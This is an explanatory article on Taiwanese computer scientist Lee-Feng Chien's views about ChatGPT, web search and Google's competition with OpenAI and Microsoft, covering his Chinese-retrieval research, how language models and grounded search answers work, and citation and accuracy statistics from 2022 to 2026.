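# Lee-Feng Chien on Google, OpenAI and the future of web search

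## Who Lee-Feng Chien is and what he has said in public

Lee-Feng Chien (簡立峰) is a Taiwanese computer scientist who built search systems for Chinese text in the 1990s and later ran Google's Taiwan office for 14 years. His field is information retrieval, the study of how to find the documents in a collection that meet a person's need. In November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions in conversation, and people soon began to ask whether such chatbots would replace web search, the business Google was built on. Chien, who had left Google by then, has discussed the question in interviews, forums and slides, mostly in Chinese. He has done research on both technologies, first on language models, the kind of system inside a chatbot, and later on search engines.

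### Career and business ties

Chien received his doctorate from National Taiwan University in 1991. Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy, lists him as an assistant research fellow from July 1993 and as deputy director of its Institute of Information Science from August 2003 to February 2006. In the academy's profile he describes himself as one of a few pioneers of Chinese information retrieval and, to his knowledge, the first person to publish a paper on searching Chinese text at SIGIR, the field's leading conference. The system behind that 1995 paper, Csmart, let people search Chinese documents with loosely worded questions, and Taiwanese companies took it over in 1995 and 1996. He then worked on mining the web for knowledge. One project compared the clickable text of links in different languages to find translations of words missing from bilingual dictionaries.

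Chien then ran Google's Taiwan office. On 11 February 2020, Mash reported in *Google Taiwan's "No. 1 Employee," Jian Lifeng, joins the board of directors* that Chien (Jian Lifeng is another romanisation of his name) had recently announced his retirement after 14 years as managing director. That would put his start in about 2006, which fits the end of his deputy directorship. The Org's *Lee-Feng Chien*, a biography written for a company board, credits him with building the office into Google's largest research and development centre in Asia, with more than 3,000 employees. It also mentions earlier consulting for Microsoft's research institute in Asia.

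The evidence that Chien ran search at Google, as well as an office, is his own statement. In a radio interview transcribed in Taiwan FactCheck Center's *AI迎來真正「電腦」時代!未來80分才及格,教育要小心「大腦外包」* (2023), he said that he had been in charge of Chinese search at Google, and that his responsibility was worldwide although he was based in Taiwan. He mentioned this in passing while explaining that tuning a search engine for a single language is expensive because it needs its own team.

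Since leaving Google, he has joined the boards of two Taiwanese companies that combine AI with the analysis of large data sets. He is an independent director and audit committee member at Appier and a director at iKala. The Org dates the Appier seat from February 2019, but Mash reported it as news a year later. The later date is more likely, because Chien still ran Google Taiwan in February 2019. On the radio in 2023, he named both companies among the start-ups he had helped to expand abroad but did not mention his board seats. Those seats may color his hopes for Taiwanese software firms, as his long service as a Google manager may color his judgments on Google.

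### How a search engine works

In his 2002 slides, *Information Retrieval Techniques for Spoken Language Processing*, Chien described the parts of a search engine for speech researchers. The basic design is still in use.

1. Crawling. A program called a spider fetches a page, follows the links on it to further pages, and throws out duplicates.
2. Indexing. The engine records which pages contain which words, much as the index at the back of a book does. When somebody types a query, the engine looks the words up in this record and does not have to read the web again. In 2002 Chien put the web at 3 billion pages and Google's equipment at 20,000 PCs.
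3. Ranking. The engine scores the pages that match and puts the best first.
4. Showing links. The user gets a list, opens a page or two, and works out the answer from them.

Most of the ingenuity goes into ranking. The classical method treats each text as a list of word counts, that is, as a vector, and measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

cos(d, d′) = (d · d′) / (|d| |d′|)

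Chien's slides give two sentences to compare, "The man said that a space age man appeared" and "Those men appeared to say their age". They share two words, "appeared" and "age", and their cosine similarity using plain word counts is 2/√77, or about 0.23. A person would judge them much more similar, but the method does not match "man" with "men" or "said" with "say" unless the words are first reduced to their stems. Search engines also adjust the counts so that words found in few documents weigh more than words found everywhere.

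On the web, links also help. Many links to a page are a sign of popularity or authority, and the words in those links show how other sites describe it. Chien's example was Academia Sinica's home page, which others might link to with the words "Highest Government Research Institution in Taiwan". A search engine can then find the page for those words even if they don't appear on it. He also said that users no longer look at the second page of results. This makes precision (the share of the results that are relevant) matter more to them than recall (the share of all the relevant pages that the engine finds).

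### Why Chinese is harder to index

All of this assumes that the engine can separate text into words, but Chinese, unlike English, doesn't mark words with spaces. Chien liked to illustrate the problem with 一台大電腦, which means "a large computer" when divided as 一台 / 大 / 電腦. But 台大 is also the common short name of National Taiwan University, so 台大電腦 between the words for "attend" and "conference" refers to a computer conference at the university. When 台大電腦 comes before the word for "company", it becomes the name of a firm.

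An engine can avoid the problem by indexing single characters, but this takes more space, slows searches and produces false matches. Chien's example of a false match was 電腦科學, "computer science", whose last three characters mean "brain science". The engine can instead use a dictionary to divide the text into words, but it then has trouble with words missing from the dictionary, which tend to be names. By Chien's figures, about half of all queries were names of people and companies.

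His best-known paper is an attempt to find the words without relying on a dictionary. Chien, Huang and Chien (1997), in *Pat-tree-based Keyword Extraction for Chinese Information Retrieval*, described a program that takes a set of related documents and picks out the strings of characters that behave like terms. An earlier method, by Sproat and Shih, had scored neighbouring characters x and y by their mutual information,

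I(x, y) = log p(x, y) − log p(x) − log p(y),

which is high when the two turn up together more often than chance would predict. That finds terms of two characters and no others, while many Chinese names and technical terms are longer.

The PAT tree gets round the limit by storing every string that begins at some character and runs on to the end of its phrase. In Chien's worked example the text is 個人電腦 ("personal computer") followed by 人腦 ("human brain"). It has six characters and so six starting points:

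個人電腦, 人電腦, 電腦, 腦, 人腦, 腦

The tree stores strings with the same beginning on the same branch. The program finds how often a sequence of any length occurs by counting the entries that begin with it: two for 人, two for 腦, one for 電腦. It then uses these counts to check whether the characters in a sequence tend to occur together, and whether the sequence tends to appear with one particular character to its left or right. A sequence that nearly always has the same character before it is probably a fragment of something longer.

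Chien's 2002 slides report a test of a version of the method that adds documents one after another, run on 1,872 abstracts of political news from July 1997. At a middling threshold, the program extracted 1,455 terms, of which 1,135 were correct, a precision of 78%. Of the correct terms, 258 were not in the dictionary. Recall was 44%. A stricter threshold raised precision to 86% but cut recall to 7%. The method needs terms to be repeated, so it is weakest on rare ones, and Chien ended the slide by asking what to do about them.

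### How a language model works

A language model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, from the text before it. Chien explained this on the radio with the unfinished sentence "today's weather is very ..." (今天天氣很). A huge number of words in the dictionary could come next, but a listener thinks of "good" or "bad" because past experience has narrowed the choice. If the speaker has already mentioned a gale and pouring rain, the listener will say "bad". Chien compared this to the game in which each player continues the last player's words. The model learns to predict words from statistics on large amounts of text rather than from a linguist's rules.

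Engineers wanted language models long before chatbots, mainly for speech recognition, where many words sound alike. Lin-shan Lee (李) gives an example in *Language Modelling*, lecture notes for students at National Taiwan University. A microphone picks up something that could be "the computer is listening" or "they come tutor is list sunny", and the model should give the sensible sentence the higher probability.

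Lee was a co-author of Chien's during his doctoral years, and this was the sort of language model Chien worked on then. The radio host, Huang Chao-hui, introduced him as the first scholar in Taiwan to write a doctoral thesis on large language models, and the programme's blurb repeated it. That is wrong by several orders of magnitude. Large language models have billions of adjustable numbers and learn from a good part of the public web, and in 1991 neither the machines nor the web text existed. What did exist can be seen in Chien, Chen and Lee (1991), in *A Preference-first Language Processor Integrating the Unification Grammar and Markov Language Model*, published in the year of his doctorate. Their system knew 1,550 words. It learned its statistics from Taiwanese primary-school textbooks and ran on an IBM PC/AT, a desktop machine. Each word's probability depended only on the word before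 it, so that a whole sentence had the probability

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | wₙ₋₁).

Such a model could hold at most about 2.4 million word pairs, the number possible with 1,550 words. On the radio, Chien put the size of GPT-3-generation models at 175 billion, roughly 70,000 times as many.

Chien and colleagues tested the small model on 200 sentences from magazines, newspapers and books, all made up of words the system knew. A hand-written grammar of about 60 rules got 73.8% of the words right on its own, and the model's statistics alone got 82.2%. Together they got 98.3% right, taking 25 seconds a sentence. A faster search cut the time to about 5 seconds, with 93.8% correct.

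Chien did not contradict his host about the thesis, though he went on to explain how much bigger "large" is now. He also recalled that PCs had not yet come out when his generation trained its language models, which does not fit the machine in his own paper. His spoken recollections are best taken as approximate.

A modern model makes the same kind of prediction with a neural network. During training, the network guesses the next token (a word or word-piece). A program compares the guess with the real text and adjusts the network's weights slightly to make the right token more likely. After many repetitions, the model can write whole answers, one token at a time. Chien told his listeners that a model at this first stage has learned from both good and bad material and will swear. Developers therefore train it further on cleaner, selected material, and users then steer it with prompts, the instructions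 they type.

He added that the model keeps improving as people use it, so every user is its teacher. This is true only indirectly. The model's weights do not change during a chat, but the company may later train the model on saved conversations.

Lin and Lu (2023), in *Former Google director sees long-term needs for Taiwan to cultivate large language*, reported his view that different languages can be treated as token systems and pose no great difficulty for AI models. His old research problem was working out where a term such as 台大 begins and ends. A large model can learn from context which characters belong together, so nobody has to settle this beforehand.

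### His statements since ChatGPT

Chien's views on search have to be pieced together from the following occasions, because he has not written a single long account of them. The records of these occasions differ a good deal in how close they are to his own words.

- On 28 December 2022, four weeks after ChatGPT's release, he spoke to DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper. Lin and Wu, in *Lee-Feng Chien, former Google Taiwan director, on why IC design sector breeds*, is a press report in English, nearly all paraphrase, and much of it concerns chip designers who found companies. He called ChatGPT a "firepower display" by OpenAI and already a threat to the big technology companies, but unsuitable as a search engine.
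- On 22 March 2023 he spoke at a forum of the Taiwan Internet and E-Commerce Association, of which he was honorary vice chairman. The source is again a DIGITIMES press report, by Lin and Lu. It covers Nvidia, cloud budgets and whether Taiwan needs language models of its own, and has nothing on search.
- In early October 2023 came the interview on National Education Radio. The Taiwan FactCheck Center dated its transcript 3 October. This is the fullest record and the only one with his spoken words at length, including a direct comparison of ChatGPT with a search engine. 吳 and 張, in *AI讓我們八十分才算及格!如何面對真正「電腦」時代*, is a short article on the same interview, so it adds no independent evidence.
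- In March 2024 he addressed an AI forum in Taipei. The Taipei Times ran a press report with several direct quotations in English. He argued that "the real oil is data, and semiconductors are just a conduit", and he worried that few Taiwanese were using ChatGPT.
- In January 2026 a website of National Pingtung University of Science and Technology posted his slides, Chien (簡), in *企業AI賦能與未來人才* (roughly, "AI for companies and the talent of the future"). The words are his, but they are headings and charts without the talk that went with them, so the reasoning between one slide and the next is partly guesswork. By this time he was dealing with Google's Gemini 3 model, with agents (models that carry out a task in several steps instead of only answering), and with shopping inside what he called an "answer engine".

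## Why Chien said a chatbot is not a search engine

People were already comparing ChatGPT with Google when Chien spoke to DIGITIMES in December 2022. Lin and Wu briefly paraphrase him as saying that ChatGPT was unsuitable as a search engine because its conversations were not real-time and lacked order, and it did not name its sources. Ten months later, on National Education Radio, he made the comparison at more length and added that the answers might be false. He also said that although ChatGPT is not a search engine, people can think of it as an advanced one, which seems to take back his main claim.

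### The objections of December 2022

Chien's complaint that chatbots are out of date comes from the way companies build models. A search engine can recrawl a changed page and correct that one entry in its index, but correcting a single fact in a language model is harder. In the interview transcribed by the Taiwan FactCheck Center, Chien said that a new version means training the model almost from scratch. He put the cost at about US$10 million a run, on some 10,000 specialised chips, with no guarantee of a good result. Companies therefore rarely trained new versions, and their models' knowledge became outdated.

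In an early 2023 essay on whether ChatGPT could replace Google, Tristan Greene pointed out that Google's most common queries concern breaking news and local or personal matters such as restaurants and banks. He judged ChatGPT useless for most of these queries because it had no information from the internet after 2021.

What Chien meant by "order" is less clear, since Lin and Wu do not explain it. A specialist in information retrieval would likely take the word to mean ranking, and ChatGPT gives one block of prose with no ranked alternatives. He may also have meant that the conversations rambled. Ranking is more likely because he was comparing ChatGPT with a search engine, but this is a guess based on an English paraphrase.

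Redesigning the interface would not have let the ChatGPT of 2022 show its sources, because training keeps no record of which passage of text changed which weights. When a user asked where a statement came from, ChatGPT had nothing to look up. It could only write a plausible-looking reference, the same way it wrote everything else.

Chien also touched on correctness in the same 2022 interview, though he did not list it among his objections. He said the standard for machine intelligence used to be sounding human (the Turing test), but now an AI has to "do the right things". He added that teams at Stanford University were already working on a new measure.

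### How it can be both

When Huang, the radio host, remarked that many people take ChatGPT for a search engine like Google, Chien said it was not one. He explained that a search engine only finds related pages, which the user then has to read. ChatGPT, he said, has probably seen articles that answer the question and gives the user a digested version, so the user doesn't have to read them. In that sense, he said, people can think of it as an advanced search engine.

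Chien says that ChatGPT is not a search engine, but he also calls it an advanced one. The statements are consistent because the first is about how ChatGPT works and the second is about what the user gets. In the form he described, ChatGPT did not search anything, but it gave users an answer that they would have had to put together from several pages if they had used a search engine.

ChatGPT had processed the articles during training, months or years before somebody asked it a question, and kept only the weights. It answered from those weights, much as a person answers from memory. Chien's explanation blurs this point, and a listener could easily suppose that ChatGPT looks up the articles when asked.

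The saved step was also useful, because somebody who opens three pages may notice that they disagree, that one is four years old, or that another belongs to a company selling the product in question. A reader given a single digested answer can't notice these things. The lack of order and sources that Chien complained of in 2022 is largely a consequence of the convenience he described in 2023.

Changes to Google's search have since weakened his contrast too. WNYC's *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?* describes how it now tries to answer the question itself, which spares users some of the reading.

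### Rich people and trains

Chien's best-known example concerns the richest people in Taiwan. He said the model can more or less answer who the richest person is, though its answer may be out of date. It might name Terry Gou (郭台銘), the founder of Foxconn, when the richest is now, say, Barry Lam (林百里), the founder of Quanta. But if the user asks for the ten richest, the model will make names up. He said this is because people do not write articles that name all ten, so the list is not in the training data and would have to come from a database.

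Huang objected that some news reports might do that, even if they were out of date. She had a point, since business magazines publish rich lists. Chien then raised the number to twenty names, and then to ninety-nine, for which he was sure no report existed.

The example works better as an argument about how often a fact appears. Thousands of articles name the richest person in a country, and training on them makes that name a very likely continuation. Few articles mention the person in 37th place, so many names are about equally likely there, and the model still has to write one because the user asked for a hundred. Long lists also give errors more chances. Suppose that a model gets each name right 95% of the time and that the errors are independent. The chance of a faultless list is then

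0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% for ten names, and 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6% for a hundred.

In practice the odds would be worse, because the later names are the harder ones.

Chien attributed the problem to the model's obedience. It makes up as many items as the user asks for, whether ten or a hundred. But if the user adds that they must all be real, he said, the model "gets scared" and replies that it is not sure and that the user should check. The added words make a cautious reply more likely but give the model no new knowledge. Chien concluded that the reliability of an answer depends partly on how the user asks.

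His second example was the train from Taipei to Kaohsiung. He said a user who wants to know whether it is running, or which train to book, should never believe ChatGPT, because the question needs a live database, not web pages from two years ago. Unlike in the rich list example, a model could have learned the 2021 timetable perfectly and still give the wrong departure time.

### Breakfast, and the same answer for everyone

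Chien said that people all over the world who ask ChatGPT what to have for breakfast will get the same advice, perhaps a hamburger, because most of the training text is in English. Users who want an answer better suited to them have to provide background, such as that they live in Taiwan or do not like greasy food. He thought Taiwanese people were badly prepared for this because they grew up in schools where teachers set the questions and pupils answer them.

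Chien said the fault behind this example was the one he cared about most, and that few people noticed it. Different people who ask a chatbot the same question get the same, largely American answer. Asking in Chinese, French or Japanese does not help, he said, because the model treats every language as information and draws on the same mostly American material. By his figures, about 70% of the text on the web was in English and less than 2% was in Chinese, and only part of that Chinese text was in the traditional script used in Taiwan.

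Greene observed that somebody who puts the same query to ChatGPT in five sessions may get five different answers, which may even contradict each other, so Chien's claim is wrong if taken literally. The answers vary because the program picks each token partly at random from the likely ones. But Chien's point holds for the odds of each answer, because the same weights set them for a user in Taipei and a user in Texas. If hamburgers are a likely answer to a question about breakfast for one user, they are likely for the other, unless something in the conversation distinguishes the two.

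Chien's breakfast example involved little harm, but his legal example was more serious. A Taiwanese driver who asks ChatGPT what to do after an accident could receive advice based on American law. He joked that anyone who believed it might as well change passports. He wanted Taiwan to have its own models for law and education, and suggested further training an existing model because building one from scratch was beyond the country's means. He also feared that smaller cultures would fade, and compared this with Microsoft's support for only forty-odd written languages, which he said had led to the loss of more than 900 others. He offered no evidence for that claim, which attributes a great deal of history to one company.

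### How a grounded answer is made

Chien was describing a model that answers from its weights alone. Companies have since connected models to search engines so that the models can give grounded answers, which are based on pages the search engine finds. Microsoft did this with Bing in February 2023, months before Chien's radio interview, and OpenAI added search to ChatGPT in 2024. Oliver Jay, a managing director at OpenAI, explained the company's reason in *OpenAI's international managing director explains how the ChatGPT developer thinks about AI* (Lim, 2025). He said OpenAI had not set out to enter the search market, but users wanted agents, and agents had to be able to find information.

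The usual procedure has five steps.

1. Query. The system decides whether the question calls for a search. If it does, the model turns the question into one or more short queries, which marketers call grounding queries. Users and website owners seldom see them. According to Seer Interactive's *Seer's AI "Need-To-Knows" for June 2026* (2026), Bing was the first service to show them to the owners of websites.
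2. Retrieval. A search engine handles these queries much as it would a person's.
3. Reading. The program copies passages from the top pages into the model's context window, the amount of text that the model can take in at once, next to the user's question.
4. Writing. The model predicts the answer token by token, as before, but the passages now affect the odds. Instead of P(answer | question), it works with P(answer | question, passages). A name that was one of many candidates becomes by far the likeliest if it stands in the retrieved text.
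5. Citation. The system attaches links to the pages it used, often sentence by sentence.

This is a large improvement for the rich list. If a magazine has published the hundred names, the model can copy them from the page instead of guessing, but if nobody has, the problem Chien described remains. For the train, a fetched timetable shows which trains should run, but the model still needs the railway's own database to find delays and free seats. Some systems can now reach such data. Lim reports that OpenAI's "connectors" let ChatGPT draw on a user's files and messages in Outlook, Microsoft Teams and SharePoint, and a railway could offer a similar link.

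Each step can also go wrong. The query may not capture what the user wants to know, the top page may be bad, the model may add a claim that no passage supports, and a link may lead to a page that does not support the sentence beside it.

### Currency and order today

OpenAI promises timely answers with clear and relevant sources in *搜尋* ("Search"), a collection of help pages. So when ChatGPT searches the web, Chien's objection about out-of-date answers has mostly lapsed. But ChatGPT searched for only 34.5% of queries in February 2026, down from 46% in late 2024, according to MediaPost's *Search Fills Gaps For AI Chat Queries*. The figures come from an analysis by the marketing-data company Semrush of more than a billion lines of US clickstream data, which are records of the pages people visit.

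For the remaining two thirds of queries, the age of the training data still matters. According to MediaPost, the data behind ChatGPT in January 2026 ended in June 2024, 19 months earlier. Chien had complained in 2023 of pages two years old, so the model was hardly more up to date than the one he described. Many of these queries, such as requests to polish a letter, don't need fresh facts. The risk is with queries that do need them but that ChatGPT answers from memory, in the same confident prose as the rest.

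OpenAI also offers some workplaces an "offline" search, which uses web pages that the company has indexed and stored. Its answers can be only as current as the stored copies. ChatGPT has moved closer to a search engine since 2022, because OpenAI now keeps an index of web pages.

If by "order" Chien meant ranking, it has returned, but users cannot see it. The marketing agency Salience (2026) cites the search expert Lily Ray as saying that every major AI search product depends on how pages rank in an underlying search index. A chatbot user sees an answer with perhaps a few links and cannot tell which pages ranked fourth or fifth. This may not matter much. Chien himself remarked in 2002 that people no longer looked at the second page of results.

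### How often ChatGPT cites a source

ChatGPT can now cite sources, but most of its answers don't include any. *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026), by the web traffic measurement company Similarweb, puts the share of US ChatGPT prompts with citations at about 6.8% in May 2026, up from 1.6% in June 2025. The share jumped in October 2025, then declined for about four months.

The figure is a share of all prompts, including requests to write code or draft an email, where nobody expects a source. The share of ChatGPT's searches that end in a link must be much higher. The figure also can't be compared with Semrush's 34.5% to work out how many searched answers lack links, because the two companies use different data and may count different things.

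About 23% of prompts on travel and hospitality had citations, as did about 20% of those on cars, but under 4% of those on professional services. Similarweb says ChatGPT cites sources more often when people compare things they can check, such as flights or hotels, and less often when they want general advice.

Links in an answer are not always sources, either. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's search so that company names in an answer became links. Within three weeks, according to Salience, the share of visits from ChatGPT that landed on a homepage rose from about 25% to nearly 60%. A homepage rarely supports any particular statement. Only 1.7% of the pages ChatGPT cited were homepages, while 65% were two or three folders down in a website's address structure. So most people who click are visiting a company's site, and few can be checking what ChatGPT told them. Search Engine Journal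 probably goes too far in concluding from the 6.8% that the other 93 answers in 100 "send nobody anywhere", because links on company names do not seem to count as citations.

### Whether the sources are right

Greene had predicted in 2023 that access to the live web would not stop chatbots from fabricating answers. A 2025 test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave this some support. 電腦王阿達's *別太相信 AI 搜尋引擎,研究發現 76% 時間裡都「錯得很有自信」*, an article on a Taiwanese technology blog, describes the design. The researchers gave excerpts from different publishers' news articles to eight chatbots with live search, including ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Microsoft Copilot, Google's Gemini and two versions of Grok. Each chatbot had to identify the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The researchers sorted the replies into six classes, from fully correct to completely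 wrong, with separate classes for no answer and for publishers who had blocked the chatbot's crawler.

According to the blog's headline, the chatbots were "confidently wrong" 76% of the time. This figure is second-hand and combines tools that may have differed considerably. A safer conclusion is that wrong answers were common and the chatbots seldom admitted doubt.

The task suits Chien's argument because search indexes are built to find the page that contains a given string of words, and an ordinary search engine should do this easily. These chatbots had search and still often failed. But the test covered only tracing quotations, so it gives no error rate for everyday questions, and the companies have since replaced the models it used. Chien's advice to check the answers still holds, though checking is easier than in 2022 because users can now discover a wrong link by clicking on it.

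### Whether answers are still the same for everyone

Chatbots now have more information about the person asking. According to OpenAI's help pages, ChatGPT's search results can depend on the user's location, for example in searches for restaurants. The Taiwanese technology site iThome reports that Google has introduced Personal Intelligence, which uses a person's Gmail, photos and purchase records to tailor answers to their past experience, such as when it plans a trip or recommends a product. With these data, a chatbot could work out that a user lives in Taiwan and avoids greasy food, which Chien told his listeners to type in themselves.

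That helps more with questions about breakfast than with questions about law. Information that the driver lives in Taipei should steer the model towards Taiwanese law, but unless the model fetches the statute, it relies on what it learned from the small share of its training text that covers that law. Of the categories Similarweb reported, ChatGPT's citation rate was lowest in professional services, which presumably includes many legal questions. Some prompts in that category will be requests to draft a contract or a letter, but the rest are close to the case that worried Chien, in which a Taiwanese user asks about a legal problem and gets an answer that doesn't indicate which country's law it follows.

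## How Chien compares Google with OpenAI and Microsoft

Chien thought ChatGPT was a poor search engine. According to Lin and Wu, however, in December 2022 he considered this "firepower display" a threat to the large technology companies, even though it was not yet a product. He expected those companies to put resources into similar technology.

ChatGPT was then a free research preview, and OpenAI began selling subscriptions about five weeks later. The forecast about rivals was unlikely to be wrong, since according to Seer Interactive there were already reports that month of a "code red" at Google, meaning that its managers saw the technology as a serious threat.

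Chien did not say what was under threat, and he may have meant Google's standing in research as much as its search engine. Both of the earlier breakthroughs he named came from Google: the language model BERT, released in 2018, and AlphaGo, the Go-playing program built by its DeepMind team. He said that computers that recognised objects had begun to scare people, and that computers that conversed naturally made them "freak out".

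Paul Buchheit, the creator of Gmail, made a bolder forecast than Chien, predicting that chatbots could make ordinary search engines obsolete within two years, according to *Gmail creator predicts A.I. bots like ChatGPT will destroy search engines* (Hearing, 2023). At about the same time, The Economist's *Is Google's 20-year dominance of search in peril?* estimated that all other search engines together had barely a tenth of daily searchers. Google still had roughly 90% of the market when OpenAI showed a search prototype in 2024, according to OODA Loop's *Google's Next Existential Battle*. Chien's warning has held up better than Buchheit's, partly because Chien gave no date.

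### Conversation as OpenAI's advance

In the October 2023 radio interview transcribed by the Taiwan FactCheck Center, Chien described OpenAI's achievement more precisely, separating the ability to answer questions from the ability to converse. He said everybody was at about the same level in answering questions, and the systems Google had already built were neither much better nor much worse. But nobody had ever met a computer that conversed as well as OpenAI's, he said, and this ability amazed even the leading scientists at Google and Microsoft.

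The distinction makes technical sense. To turn a text predictor into ChatGPT, OpenAI had people write sample replies and rank alternative ones. It trained a second model to predict those rankings, then adjusted the first to favor replies that people would rank highly. At every turn, the program also gives the model the conversation up to that point, so a user can follow up with "and something cheaper?" and get a sensible reply. None of this adds much knowledge, so one model can be far easier to use than a rival even if it contains no more information.

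Chien's account of Google's side is less reliable. He had left Google in early 2020, before the systems he was comparing existed, and he cited no test. Google had presented LaMDA, a model designed for dialogue, in 2021 but had not opened it to the general public. So OpenAI's lead in conversation came partly from letting everybody try its system.

He expected conversation to become the normal way to use a computer. People would give instructions in their native language instead of a programming language. Shoppers would describe what they wanted to an online store, as they would to a shopkeeper.

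Google's later products fit this forecast fairly well. In May 2026, the company enlarged its search box to make room for natural-language questions (Fortune, 2026). Three months later, Google said voice was the most common way of communicating with AI, at 63%, according to ETtoday's *Gemini 使用人數破 10 億大關！Google 秀數據* (2026). It is unclear whether that is a share of users or of requests, and Google has reason to pick a flattering measure because it is promoting a voice assistant. Typing also remains an option, since Google kept the search box.

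### Why he thought search companies had the advantage

In the same interview, Chien argued that very few companies could build a large language model. The model needs the text of the whole web and about 10,000 AI chips. He said only the operator of a large search engine, such as Google, could crawl and store that much text. Only companies running enormous web services already had the data, the machines and the people. He estimated that fewer than ten companies in the world could run a search engine that large, nearly all of them American or Chinese.

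Chien said that cloud computing had moved work from the personal computer to warehouses of servers, and that Google had several million servers. The services running on them collected more data than any company had seen before. AI needed both the servers and the data, so the web companies were well placed when scientists made their breakthroughs. To support his comparison of data with oil, Chien told an audience in Taipei in March 2024 that Microsoft, Apple, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Amazon were data companies and among the world's most valuable, according to the Taipei Times (2024).

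Chien cited Baidu as evidence from China. He said it was the first company there to release a chatbot because it was a search engine. But Baidu had also spent years on AI research, and a single example is not enough to tell which of the two mattered.

The obvious counterexample was OpenAI, the company Chien was being asked about, which had no search engine when it built ChatGPT. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 and which now competes with both OpenAI and Google, had none either. The Chinese company DeepSeek is an even harder case for him. It grew out of High-Flyer, an investment fund that trades by algorithm. High-Flyer had announced its work on language models by May 2023, according to ChinaTalk, some months before Chien's interview. A participant's summary in Geopolitechs' *An Informative Closed-Door Discussion on DeepSeek* even calls algorithmic trading DeepSeek's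 "business model".

DeepSeek also undercuts Chien's claim that China's generative AI would be held back because Baidu searched only Chinese pages while Google searched everything. A laboratory in China can train on English pages too. In early 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 on benchmarks, according to *Three Takeaways from DeepSeek's Big Week*.

Chien's later slides no longer treat search as the requirement for competing in AI, and put more emphasis on money than on who has crawled the web. In 2023 he had said that only a few American companies had the means to train such models. In Chien's (簡) slides of January 2026, a few companies in the United States and China, the "G2", control the development of AI. He compares the market value of the seven biggest companies, US$21 trillion, with China's annual output of US$19 trillion. The two figures measure different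 things, since market value reflects all of a company's expected future earnings and annual output covers only one year's production.

### What a public crawl supplies, and what an index adds

Chien wrongly assumed that a company has to crawl the web itself to get data. Common Crawl, a non-profit, gives away copies of billions of web pages. OpenAI took about 60% of the training mix for GPT-3, the 2020 predecessor of ChatGPT's model, from a filtered version of this collection. The rest came from other web pages, books and Wikipedia.

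Such a collection is good enough for training because a model learns from patterns that recur across many pages. If the crawl misses a clinic's website, or holds a copy from last spring, the model still learns Chinese grammar and the symptoms of flu. But to answer a query about the clinic's opening hours, a search engine needs that page, preferably a copy from the same day. Google also has decades of records of what people searched for and which results they chose, and no public crawl contains those.

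An index still matters when a chatbot looks things up. John Battelle, a writer on the search business, argued in Battelle Media's *What's SearchGPT Really About?* that OpenAI lacked the resources to take on Google in search. He speculated that OpenAI's real purpose in announcing its search prototype was to make the way it had gathered training data look better. The show notes of the podcast Off Topic list a headline from the technology publication The Information about OpenAI challenging Google "While Using Its Search Data". OpenAI thus collected its training text first and needed an index afterwards, the opposite of the order Chien described.

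An American court also treated Google's index as an advantage. In 2025, after ruling that Google had illegally monopolised search, the judge ordered the company to share some index and user data with qualified competitors.

Chien was more accurate about computing. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 chips for the final training run of V3, the model underlying R1, about a fifth of his figure. That count excludes earlier experiments, and High-Flyer had already assembled a cluster of about 10,000 chips. Anthropic rents much of its computing from Amazon and Google, which are also among its investors. *Three Takeaways from DeepSeek's Big Week* cites better algorithms as one reason training costs were falling fast. Even so, the newcomers needed a wealthy parent company or partner.

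Chien counted people among the search companies' assets, but some of Google's have since chosen to leave for rivals. Noam Shazeer, who co-led the development of Google's Gemini models, announced in June 2026 that he was moving to OpenAI, according to TechNews' *震撼業界！Gemini 共同負責人 Noam Shazeer 加入 OpenAI* (2026). A week later, TechNews' *AI 人才出走潮未歇，二名 Google 研究人員轉投 Anthropic 陣營* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, two other important contributors to Gemini, were leaving for Anthropic.

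### Microsoft's part

Microsoft, OpenAI's rich partner, first invested in the company in 2019. The following year it announced a supercomputer built for OpenAI with 10,000 graphics chips, the number Chien later said was needed to enter the field. OODA Loop puts Microsoft's investment at US$13 billion.

Microsoft also had a search engine, Bing. In February 2023, it added an OpenAI model to Bing that was more advanced than the one in ChatGPT. Stratechery's *New Bing, and an Interview with Kevin Scott and Sam Altman* found the result much better informed about the current web.

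OpenAI and Microsoft have since loosened their ties. OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 left Microsoft with a stake of about 27% and rights to use OpenAI's models and products until 2032. It also gave OpenAI more freedom to buy computing power elsewhere.

Chien is not known to have commented on the partnership, but he has mentioned Microsoft in other contexts. Lin and Lu report that in March 2023 he said the chip designer Nvidia wanted to be "the Microsoft of the AI industry". He meant that Nvidia needed a software platform to support its hardware, and that software carried lower risks and higher margins. On the radio that October, he predicted that people using Microsoft Word or Google Docs would soon give the program a summary, let it write a draft and then correct the draft.

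### Google's response

Google had plenty of research and computers when ChatGPT appeared. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had declared it an "A.I.-first" company in 2016, but ChatGPT caught it off guard and set off six frantic months, according to Fortune. Google presented its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. Nylen (2025) recounts in *Will AI disrupt Google's dominance of search?* that the launch went so badly that the share price fell 8% in a day.

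Nylen also reports a contrarian view from the hosts of the business podcast *Acquired*, who think the weak launch of Bard helped Google in court. The judge in the monopoly case concluded that AI would bring Google new competition, and partly for that reason left most of its business alone.

Chien mentioned Bard only in passing in October 2023. He said that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all wanted to make children's versions of their chatbots, much as YouTube had done with YouTube Kids.

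In early 2024 Google renamed Bard to Gemini, after the models behind it. The Information later wrote that Gemini still looked like a disaster that spring. In May 2024 Google began putting AI Overviews, its generated summaries, above search results in the United States. A year later it opened AI Mode, a conversational form of search, to all American users, as iThome reported.

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025. Techbang's *Google真的要緊張了!72% ChatGPT用戶直接把 AI 設成首頁,搜尋習慣大洗牌!* cites reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then declared a "code red" of his own. It also cites reports that ChatGPT's usage fell by 6% after the release, and that Google agreed to work with Apple on its AI features. In 2024 Apple had been adding ChatGPT to its assistant, Siri.

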